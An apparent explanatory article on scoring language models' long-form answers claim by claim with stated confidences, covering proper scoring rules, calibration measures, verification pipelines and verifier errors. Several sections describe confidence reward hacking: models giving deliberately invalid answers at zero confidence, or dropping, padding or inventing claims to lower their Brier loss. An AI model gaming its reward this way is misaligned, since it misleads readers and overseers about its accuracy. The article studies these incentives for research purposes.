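# Scoring long-form model answers claim by claim with stated confidences

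## Claims, confidences and scoring rules

Claim-level confidence scoring is a way to evaluate, and increasingly to train, language models that write long factual answers. These models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the prose gives readers little help in telling them apart. One remedy is to have the model attach a probability to each claim. A person, or more often a program, then checks each claim against evidence, and a formula compares the probabilities with the results. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of a large set of claims, about nine in ten should be true.

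A short answer is simple to score, because a question about the capital of Australia calls for one answer, one probability and one check. A biography is harder because it makes many claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break up biographies written by ChatGPT and counted about 35 pieces of information in each, or 4.4 per sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. A single verdict on the whole text loses most of this detail. Min and colleagues give the example of two answers, one with two thirds of its facts right and the other with a tenth, which both score zero under a rule that fails any answer containing an error.

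A single confidence for the whole answer is too coarse in the same way. A confidence of 0.8 on a biography could mean that every statement is probably right, or that four in five are nearly certain and the fifth is a guess. Too much confidence in one statement can also cancel out too little in another. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven open models and found that calibration error (defined below) was nearly always larger for single claims than for whole answers. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, with confidence estimated by sampling further answers and counting how many repeated the claim, the error was 5.6% over whole answers and 10.0% over single claims. Part of that gap arises because averages vary less than the values they average. But the claim-level figure is more relevant, because readers rely on single statements.

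### What gets scored

A *claim* is a short statement from an answer that someone could check on its own, and it is *atomic* if it carries a single piece of information. An *extractor*, usually another language model, splits the answer into claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The *stated confidence* $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to $c_i$ being true. A *verifier* compares the claim with evidence and gives it a *label* $z_i$, usually 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported.

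A claim's label depends on the evidence it is checked against. Min and colleagues checked whether a given source, in their case Wikipedia, supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in a global sense. Their measure also assumes that the verdict is not open to debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is strong, since it gives a subject's birthplace the same weight as a murder conviction.

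*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the verifier labels 1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i .$$

*Factual recall* is the share of required facts that an answer contains. It is harder to compute than precision because somebody first has to decide which facts are required. Min and colleagues left recall for future work, and noted that a model can raise its precision by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer.

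Suppose a model writes a short biography of a minor physicist. It gives a year of birth, says the physicist "studied physics in Leiden", and credits the physicist with a prize. Suppose also that, given the model's evidence, these three claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 of being true. Each claim is either true or false, but of all the claims the model might make on evidence as weak as its evidence for the prize, 60% would be true. Precision gives the three claims equal weight, however sure the model was of each, so scoring the confidences requires another measure.

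### The Brier loss and the logarithmic score

That tool came from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A *proper scoring rule* is a rule for scoring a stated probability whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. Two strictly proper rules dominate the work on language models. For a stated confidence $p$ and a label $z$ they are

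$$\text{Brier loss} = (p - z)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic score} = z \ln p + (1-z)\ln(1-p).$$

A low Brier loss is good, and so is a high logarithmic score, which is never above zero. The literature uses both sign conventions, sometimes for the same rule, so it helps to check whether higher or lower values are better in a given paper.

The proof that honesty is optimal under the Brier loss takes three lines. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true. The label is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss from stating $p$ is

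$$L(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$L'(p) = -2q(1-p) + 2(1-q)p = 2(p-q),$$

which is zero only at $p = q$. The second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum. Multiplying out the expected loss also gives a more useful form, $L(p) = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. The second term is the price of misreporting. The first term remains however honest the report is, and it is largest for claims near 50:50.

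| Claim | Probability of being true | Expected Brier loss, honest report | Expected logarithmic score, honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.95 | 0.0475 | −0.199 |
| Studied physics in Leiden | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.325 |
| Prize | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.673 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.126 | −0.399 |

If the model overstates its confidence in the prize claim as 0.95, its expected loss on that claim rises from 0.24 to 0.3625. But even when the model reports its actual confidence in both claims, the expected loss on the prize claim is about five times that on the year-of-birth claim.

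The same derivation works for the logarithmic score, where the derivative $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$ is also zero only at $p = q$. The two rules differ most when confidences are near 0 or 1. A false claim stated at 0.99 incurs a Brier loss of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of −4.6. At 0.9999 the Brier loss barely changes, but the logarithmic score falls to −9.2, and it has no lower bound. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a solar-flare forecasting case where one agency's average logarithmic loss is infinite although its average Brier loss is better than a rival's. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a stated probability of zero for something very improbable as an unforgivable sin. Which rule is better remains unsettled, and people who train models with the logarithmic score tend to clip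 the confidences so that they never reach 0 or 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

Papers on model confidence usually report two further numbers. One is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort claims by stated confidence into bands, often ten, and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each band. An ECE of zero means that the average confidence in every band matches the share of true claims.

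AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every true claim has a higher confidence than every false one, and 0.5 when the confidences rank true claims above false ones no better than chance.

Either ECE or AUROC can mislead when reported alone. A thousand biographies like the one above might contain 3,000 claims, of which about 2,450 are true. If a model stated the average accuracy, 0.817, for every claim, all the claims would fall in one band, where average confidence matches the share of true claims. The ECE would then be zero apart from sampling noise. But every comparison between a true claim and a false one would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5, and the confidences would not help a reader decide which claims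 to look up. Honest confidences would also give an ECE of zero, but with an AUROC of about 0.76.

AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. The choice of bands can also change the ECE, and Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a warning that this lets an analyst manipulate the result.

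The Brier loss penalizes both failings. Its expected value is 0.150 for the lazy model and 0.126 for the honest one. Dimitriadis and colleagues express an average score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus the inherent uncertainty of the outcomes. In the biography example, uncertainty is 0.150 and miscalibration is zero for both models, so the honest model's advantage of 0.024 comes entirely from discrimination.

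The difference between the two measures also appears in real models. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model's confidences on trivia questions and then tested it on a commonsense quiz. AUROC on the quiz rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE got slightly worse, from 0.282 to 0.293, so the training would look useless there if judged by ECE alone.

### From checking facts to training confidence

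The claim-by-claim approach described here originated with FActScore, which did not include confidences. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators labelled every atomic fact against Wikipedia. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The measure is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps its definition and its three assumptions. FActScore measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether the model could have flagged its errors.

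Early work that used proper scoring rules to train language models mostly dealt with short answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. Their model first answered a question. They then kept that answer fixed, asked the model for a confidence from 0 to 10, and trained it only on the confidence. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

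Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss:

$$R = z - (p - z)^2 .$$

If the model honestly reports its chance $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, which grows with $q$. So the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of being right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, a model trained on correctness alone reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Those figures are consistent with a model that states nearly full confidence every time. RLCR brought the ECE down to 0.03 and the AUROC up to 0.69, at 62.1% accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets its ECE was 0.21, which is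 better than the alternatives but still not good.

The proof for RLCR fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier loss. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets exactly 0. The deliberate error has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model saw at most five draws from a five-way lottery and had to guess the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. Under the Brier reward, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

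Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and report that it can also arise on practical datasets. According to their analysis, the Brier loss can also lead to it if used alone or weighted more heavily than the reward for correctness. Accuracy probably stayed stable in *Rewarding Doubt* because the order of steps prevented the model from changing its answer to suit its confidence.

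Work on long answers soon followed. *LoVeC* (2025) and *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) both describe training models to state confidences within longer texts. The theory of scoring rules was not designed for forecasters who choose which events to forecast. In the tournament that Waghmare and Ziegel describe, the forecaster receives an event, states a probability and is penalized once the outcome is known. Two weather services competing on daily forecasts must forecast every day, including days when the weather is hard to predict. A model writing a biography, however, chooses whether to mention the prize and how many easy claims to include around it. The proof above establishes that 0.60 is the best confidence to state if the model mentions the prize. It does not address whether to mention it, and under an average Brier loss the model would do better to leave it out.

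## From a written answer to checked claims

The scoring rules above require a list of claims, each with a confidence and a label. A model's answer is ordinary prose, so a pipeline has to turn it into that list first. Every step of the pipeline can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose the minor physicist of the earlier example is called Johanna Visser (an invented name), and a model writes: "Johanna Visser was a Dutch physicist, born in 1891. She studied physics in Leiden. Her lectures were like a lamp in a dark room. She later won the university's gold medal." Leaving aside the claim that she was a Dutch physicist, a pipeline might produce this:

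| Text in the answer | Claim to check | Evidence | Label | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 1891" | The Dutch physicist Johanna Visser was born in 1891. | A university register gives 1891. | 1 | 0.95 |
| "studied physics in Leiden" | The Dutch physicist Johanna Visser studied physics in Leiden. | No search result mentions her studies. | 0 | 0.90 |
| "like a lamp in a dark room" | None (a figure of speech) | – | – | – |
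| "won the university's gold medal" | The Dutch physicist Johanna Visser won Leiden University's gold medal. | The list of winners does not include her. | 0 | 0.60 |

The mean Brier loss is 0.391. If Visser did study in Leiden and the search missed a document confirming it, the correct label would be 1 and the mean loss would be 0.124, about a third as large.

The best-documented procedure of this kind is *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). Liu and Wang use it to label claims, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still follows its stages, using GPT-5. In the original version, a language model lists the claims in an answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it is also given the user's question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence. This context lets it replace "she" with "Johanna Visser" and "the university" with "Leiden University". FActScore left such references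 in place and extracted claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This caused little trouble because FActScore checked each biography against one known Wikipedia article, but a search engine cannot identify who "his" refers to.

A full name may not be enough either. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The claim came from an answer about a Swedish footballer, but without added context, a document about a different Ann Jansson could support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore add just enough context to identify the person. A language model first uses its own knowledge to identify whether several people share the name and which detail, such as profession or year of birth, would distinguish them. It then rewrites the claim with that detail.

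Too much context also causes errors. A rewording that also gives Jansson's date of birth and her club would be unambiguous, but few documents about her medal would confirm all of it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer the rewording that the most documents would support. To measure the effect of adding too much, they rewrote claims from ChatGPT answers and then generated articles that supported the original claim but left out one neighbouring fact. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of claims changed from supported to unsupported. A more restrictive prompt reduced this to 3.9%. After inspecting these cases, they judged that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from the restrictive one.

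Rewriting matters even more when claims carry confidences. Suppose the model states 0.90 for "studied physics in Leiden" and the pipeline then checks "Johanna Visser, born in 1891, studied physics in Leiden". The verifier is now judging two facts. If the birth year has a 0.95 probability of being correct and the two facts are independent, the rewritten claim has only a 0.855 probability of being true, so the model would look overconfident about a claim it didn't make.

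The pipeline also has to drop statements that nobody could check. Song and colleagues keep only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and ignore advice, fiction and opinion. On GPT-4's output, this left about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in stories. In 334 of 360 judgements, three raters preferred the resulting lists to those of SAFE, an earlier pipeline that extracts everything and had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". But a filter can also discard relevant claims, and the confidences stated for them then go unscored. SAFE has a later step meant to discard irrelevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and over half of those removed were relevant.

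Song and colleagues then gather evidence by entering each claim into Google and keeping the titles, links and short text snippets of up to ten results. Human annotators found that the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, while the last did so 13.3% of the time. A verifier then reads the snippets and labels a claim supported only if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none.

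This process is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers by prompting commercial models, then trained smaller open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) tries to make their procedure faster. Cost matters more in training than in evaluation, because reinforcement learning needs new labels for every batch of answers.

The last step, matching each label to a confidence, is trivial if the model listed its claims with a number beside each one. If it attached one number to a whole sentence, that number has to cover everything in the sentence. *LoVeC* works with sentences, and its verifier grades each one from 0 to 10 rather than true or false. Suppose a sentence contains two independent claims with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, and the grade is the share of them that are true. A proper scoring rule then rewards stating the expected grade, 0.775, which is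 not the probability that the whole sentence is true. That probability is only 0.57.

### Where the confidence comes from

In *LoVeC* the model writes a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it composes the answer. This takes no further model calls, and the paper reports that it is 20 times faster than a leading method based on repeated sampling. The numbers are not independent of one another, though. When the researchers hid the earlier scores from a trained model that was rating a fixed text, the rank correlation between its confidence and the verifier's grades fell from 0.57 to 0.43. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put everything in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

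Liu and Wang have the model reason first, then list its claims with a probability for each, and then write the final text. The claims are meant to be self-contained from the start, which removes most of the extraction problem. A system can also delete doubtful claims before any reader sees them. But the labels apply to the list, and the final text could still add or distort something.

A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I believe". Readers find this natural, but someone has to convert the words into numbers before a scoring rule can use them. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts "somewhat high" to 0.65, "high" to 0.7 and "very high" to 1.0. With that table, a model whose confidence is 0.9 has to either understate it or claim certainty.

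The remaining methods compute a confidence after the answer is complete. One, called P(true), shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Another averages the probabilities of the claim's tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), although this average also depends on how predictable the wording is. A third samples more answers to the same question and uses the fraction that support the claim. If the claim is that Visser studied in Leiden and 14 of 20 further answers support it, the confidence is 0.7.

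A model controls only what it writes, such as the number after a sentence, the list with probabilities, and the hedging words. Reinforcement learning acts on outputs, so it can train a model to write 0.6 instead of 0.9 only if the model writes that number in its answer. *LoVeC* cites earlier projects that trained hedging phrases this way. A sampling frequency is different because an outside program computes it from many answers, and no single answer contains it. Training can still change such quantities by other routes. For example, fine-tuning P(true) on labelled examples in *LoVeC* raised its rank correlation with factuality on one dataset from 0.16 to 0.48. In that case, the developers adjusted a measurement, and the model did not learn from a reward which confidence to state.

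Before any training, the confidences a model writes usually track factuality less well than agreement with further samples does, so training has a lot to improve. In *LoVeC*'s tests on biographies, Llama 3 8B's 0-to-10 ratings had a rank correlation with factuality of 0.11, compared with 0.59 for agreement with ten further samples.

### Calibration of claims and of whole answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares several of these confidence sources at claim level. The researchers asked for biographies, for answers to questions about 38 topics (LongFact) and for descriptions of entities from real chatbot conversations (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

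| Source of confidence | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 further answers that support the claim | 10.0% | 0.831 | 8.5% | 0.773 |
| The same, ignoring answers that do not mention it | 37.4% | 0.642 | 12.6% | 0.585 |
| Model's rating of the claim, 0 to 10 | 26.8% | 0.711 | 3.5% | 0.669 |
| P(true), claim alone | 32.6% | 0.745 | 14.3% | 0.698 |
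| P(true), with context | 35.5% | 0.745 | 11.9% | 0.744 |

Sampling ranks claims best on both datasets, but on LongFact the model's own ratings have the lower calibration error. The change in the second row, ignoring answers that don't mention a claim, can make an invented claim look certain. If a model invents a prize in one answer and never mentions it again, no other answer contradicts it. The omissions matter because a model that keeps omitting a fact probably does not know it well.

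The earlier comparison of 10.0% error over claims with 5.6% over whole answers came from the sampling method, and the gap can be much larger. For Mistral 7B's biographies, P(true) with context had an error of 24.8% over claims and 8.3% over whole answers, so someone who looked only at whole answers would have thought these confidences fairly good. In some cases the error is lower over claims, as with Qwen2 7B's ratings on LongFact, where it was 3.5% over claims and 4.4% over whole answers.

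With sampling on Llama 3 8B's biographies, the Brier loss was 0.178 over claims and 0.033 over whole answers. Much of this gap comes from the loss that remains even under honest reporting, rather than from miscalibration. That remaining loss is smaller for whole answers because their shares of true claims vary less than the labels of single claims do.

Claim-level confidences are useful even to someone who only wants one confidence for the whole answer. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for P(true) on an entire biography, the calibration error was 45.1%. Asking about each claim and averaging the results reduced it to 27.2%. Larger models were also better at judging their own claims. On biographies, the error of the ratings fell from 26.8% for Llama 3 8B to 10.6% for Llama 3 70B. With sampling, the error was 10.0% for both models.

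Sampling and self-rating partly make up for each other's mistakes. *Atomic Calibration* combined them with a weight that shifts when they disagree, which reduced the error on Llama 3 8B's biographies to 4.1% and raised AUROC to 0.852. Self-assessed confidence falls steadily from the beginning of an answer to the end, while agreement between samples is lowest in the middle. The researchers suspect that samples agree more at the beginning and end because introductions and conclusions contain general remarks that most samples repeat.

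### Rescaling the confidences afterwards

If a model's confidences are consistently too high, a developer can also correct them with a formula and leave the model unchanged. Abbasli and colleagues do this claim by claim in a pipeline with five stages. The model writes an answer and, optionally, several further samples. GPT-4o-mini extracts claims of at most 15 words and resolves the pronouns. A verifier scores each claim, and the pipeline turns this into a confidence,

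$$\text{conf}(c_i) = \alpha\,\text{freq}(c_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c_i),$$

where $\text{freq}$ is the share of samples that contain the claim, $\text{ver}$ is the verification score, and $\alpha$ is a weight chosen on separate data where such data were available. Here "verification" yields a confidence, from the model's worded certainty or its token probabilities, and not a label from outside evidence. In the fifth stage the pipeline rescales the confidences and, where needed, averages them into a figure for the whole answer.

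There are two ways to rescale. Both work on the log-odds of a confidence, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the result back with the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns log-odds into a probability:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } p' = \sigma(\ell/T), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } p' = \sigma(a\ell + b).$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift all the confidences up or down. Developers fit $T$, or $a$ and $b$, on labeled claims. As long as $T$ and $a$ are positive, neither method changes the order of the claims, so neither can improve AUROC.

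Abbasli and colleagues tested the pipeline on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The baseline in this table takes its confidence from the token probabilities of the whole answer, without rescaling:

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA: baseline | ECE, TriviaQA: claim-level | ECE, TruthfulQA: baseline | ECE, TruthfulQA: claim-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.506 |
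| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.412 |

According to the paper's text, the claim-level method has a substantially lower ECE than this baseline on TriviaQA for every model, but the paper's results show the opposite for Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o had the best ECE, 0.006, but its AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and its Brier loss rose from 0.163 to 0.208. Its confidences were right on average but separated true claims from false ones less well, much like those of the lazy model in the previous section.

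On TruthfulQA, the method made calibration worse for all four models, although DeepSeek-R1, which had a different baseline, improved from 0.325 to 0.066. Abbasli and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to fluent, confident claims that are systematically wrong. If a model has learned a misconception, asking it again mostly returns the same misconception. The experiments are also an undemanding test of long-form scoring, since each answer contained only about three to six claims. They suggest that splitting an answer into claims and rescaling their confidences does not by itself produce good confidences.

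### When the verifier is wrong

Scaling methods and reward-based training both learn from the verifier's labels, so they also learn its mistakes. The most common problem is probably the label "unsupported". Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176 (55%) and contradicted only 9 (2.8%). The other 135 (about 42%) were inconclusive, nearly all because the results did not mention some part of the claim. For their automatic verifier, the researchers merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. About 94% of the claims that would get a label of 0 were therefore inconclusive.

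More searching did not help much. The researchers read the full web pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims, which confirmed one. Two others were too vague to check. Further searches on the remaining 12 found only weak evidence against one. One response is to keep "inconclusive" as a separate label. In their first training examples, Liu and Wang set the confidence above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. This is more reasonable than treating a lack of evidence as refutation, though 0.5 is a convention and not an estimate of how many inconclusive claims are true.

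The effect on an honest forecaster is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true. Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier labels a true claim supported, and $b$ the probability that it labels a false claim supported. (These are not the $a$ and $b$ of Platt scaling.) The label is then 1 with probability

$$r = ap + b(1-p).$$

The proof for the Brier loss and the logarithmic score works as before, with $r$ in place of the probability of truth. The best confidence to state is therefore $r$. With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$,

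$$r = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

A model that honestly reports a confidence of 0.95 will look overconfident by nine percentage points, and training will push the stated confidence towards 0.86. For the other two claims about Visser, the confidences move from 0.90 to 0.82 and from 0.60 to 0.58. No stated confidence should be above 0.9 or below 0.1, however certain the model is, so a system that keeps only claims with a confidence of at least 0.95 would delete every claim.

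If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all claims, and $a$ is larger than $b$, the claims keep their order, and anyone who knows the two rates can recover the original probability as $p = (r-b)/(a-b)$. A similar correction works in evaluation. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that wrong labels distort only the accuracy in each confidence band, not the average confidence. An analyst who can estimate the average rate of wrong labels in each band can therefore correct the calibration error without knowing which labels are wrong.

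However, the error rates probably differ between claims, because search results cover celebrities far better than minor physicists. Suppose $b$ is 0.02 throughout, but $a$ is 0.98 for a film star and 0.60 for Visser. A claim about Visser with a 95% chance of being true then has a best report of 0.57, while a claim about the film star with a 70% chance has a best report of 0.69, so the less likely claim gets the higher report. A model trained on these labels would learn how well documented a claim is, which is related to whether it is true but not the same. No single formula applied to all claims would correct this.

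Experiments elsewhere in machine learning show the same shift toward less confident reports. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on clean labels and on deliberately corrupted ones. Its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy with clean labels, 12.3 points below with 20% of the labels randomly wrong, and 24.3 points below with 40% wrong. There was only one run at each noise level. The wrong labels also affected both the training and a later rescaling step, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

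A small change in a confidence threshold can greatly change how often a system abstains. *IntroConformal* (2026) removes doubtful claims from image descriptions, using a confidence threshold set on labelled examples. Flipping 15% of those labels at random raised the threshold only from 0.940 to 0.964, but it raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%. The random errors made the claims look less reliable than they were, so the system became too cautious. The paper warns that a systematic bias, such as a verifier's tendency to accept plausible falsehoods, could instead make the threshold too permissive.

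There is little evidence on how accurate the verifiers in use are. *Atomic Calibration* compares GPT's output with the researchers' own work on 30 samples and reports an error rate of 6.4%, counting both bad splits and wrong labels. Abbasli and colleagues inspected 50 examples and found extraction errors in roughly 8–12% of claims. Neither check gives separate values for $a$ and $b$, which the formula needs.

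*LoVeC* includes a larger check of the verifier alone. Two annotators graded 312 sentences from 50 answers, following the same prompt as GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.91 between the annotators and 0.88 between GPT-4o and their average. GPT-4o therefore ranks sentences almost as a second person would. But a rank correlation does not show whether a verifier is consistently too strict or too lenient, since subtracting two points from every grade would leave the correlation unchanged. And if the annotators had only the evidence that GPT-4o had, a true statement missing from that evidence would look unsupported to all of them.

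This check also does not cover the verifier that *LoVeC* used in its GRPO training (GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt). Labelling every new answer with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so a frozen copy of the model being trained graded the sentences against the retrieved evidence. The evidence should catch many mistakes. But where it is missing or ambiguous, the copy may accept a false claim because it has learned the same error. Suppose this raises $b$ to 0.5 for such claims while $a$ stays at 0.9. A claim with a 60% chance of being true then has a best report of 0.74, so the reward favours overconfidence in errors the model has already learned.

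## How claim scores are combined, and which claims each rule rewards

Once every claim has a confidence and a label, the *combination rule* turns the separate scores into one reward for the answer, usually by taking their mean or sum. The choice between the two matters because a model writing a biography decides how many claims to make and which ones, so the rule determines which claims are worth making. For a fixed set of claims the choice hardly matters, since the sum is a multiple of the mean. The calculations below assume at first that the verifier's labels are correct.

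### Why certain claims score best

In the first biography example, an honest forecaster expected a Brier loss of 0.24 on the prize and 0.0475 on the year of birth. Every strictly proper rule produces gaps of this kind. To see why, let $S(p,z)$ be the score for stating confidence $p$ when the label is $z$, with higher scores better, and let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true. The expected score is

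$$E(p,q) = q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

For each confidence $p$ the model could state, this is a straight line in $q$. Under a strictly proper rule, the highest line at any $q$ is the one for $p = q$, so the honest forecaster's expected score, $G(q) = E(q,q)$, is the maximum of all the lines and therefore convex. $G$ is strictly convex because a straight stretch would make a single confidence the best report for a range of probabilities, which strict propriety rules out.

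Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, attributes this result to Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. For the Brier loss with its sign reversed, $G(q) = -q(1-q)$. For the logarithmic score, $G(q) = q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. Both curves are lowest at 0.5 and rise to zero at 0 and 1. A strictly convex curve is always highest at an end, because every point in between lies below the straight line joining the two ends. The claims with the highest expected score are therefore those to which the model assigns a probability of 1 or, under some rules, 0.

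Under any strictly proper rule, an uncertain claim is never the best one to volunteer. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) restates a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that all such rules come from strictly convex functions. The function gives the expected score at each honestly stated confidence, and because it is convex, its curve can't peak in the middle. A designer can tilt the curve by adding a bonus for true claims, or shift it by adding a constant. Honesty remains optimal after both changes because neither depends on the stated confidence, but the curve also remains convex.

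Convexity is useful when somebody else sets the questions, because it rewards forecasters for finding things out. Suppose the model could look up the prize before answering, and the search would move its probability from 0.60 to either 0.90 or 0.30 with equal chances. Its expected Brier loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, and any informative evidence would lower it to some degree. However, a model that picks its own claims can reduce its expected loss by more without learning anything, by dropping the claim about the prize and writing that Visser was a physicist.

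The classical theory mostly leaves such choices out. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that without this assumption, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. A language model can't change whether Visser won a prize, so honesty is still optimal for each claim it makes, and only the choice of claims is left open.

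### Mean and total Brier loss

Suppose an answer has $N$ claims with a mean expected Brier loss of $\bar L$, and the model is considering one more claim. From here on the model reports honestly, so $p$ is both its stated confidence and the probability that the claim is true. The new mean would be

$$\frac{N\bar L + p(1-p)}{N+1},$$

which is below $\bar L$ exactly when $p(1-p) < \bar L$. For the three-claim biography, $\bar L$ is 0.126, and the equation $p(1-p) = 0.126$ has solutions at about 0.15 and 0.85. A fourth claim therefore improves the score only if its probability is above 0.85 or below 0.15.

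Dropping the claim with the highest expected loss lowers the mean, so a claim that was better than average can become worse than average. The prize has an expected loss of 0.24, and dropping it lowers the mean to 0.069. The claim about Leiden, at 0.09, is then worse than average, and dropping it leaves only the year of birth, at 0.0475. A model that fully followed this incentive would make only the claim it was surest of. Adding safe claims also lowers the mean. Ten extra claims at 0.99 confidence would bring it down from 0.126 to 0.037 with the prize still in the text.

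A model could also improve its mean Brier loss by adding claims with confidence below 0.15. For example, it could falsely claim that Visser was born in 1650 and attach a confidence of 0, and the loss on that claim would be zero. If the system deletes low-confidence claims before showing the answer, readers would not see the claim.

The same condition holds for people. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a low mean Brier loss, and whose current mean is $p(1-p)$ with $p$ below 0.5, should answer only questions with a probability below $p$ or above $1-p$, even if the forecaster knows every probability exactly. Their second theorem shows that if the mean loss is $b^2$, stating any probability between $b$ and $1-b$ raises it whatever the outcome. With a mean of 0.126, that range runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The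 claim about the prize, stated at 0.60, would add a loss of 0.16 if true and 0.36 if false, both above the mean.

Summing the losses is worse than averaging them because no answer can then score better than an empty one. Each claim adds $p(1-p)$, which is positive unless the model is certain, so no claim can bring the total below the empty answer's loss of zero. The total logarithmic score has the same problem, since it is never above zero.

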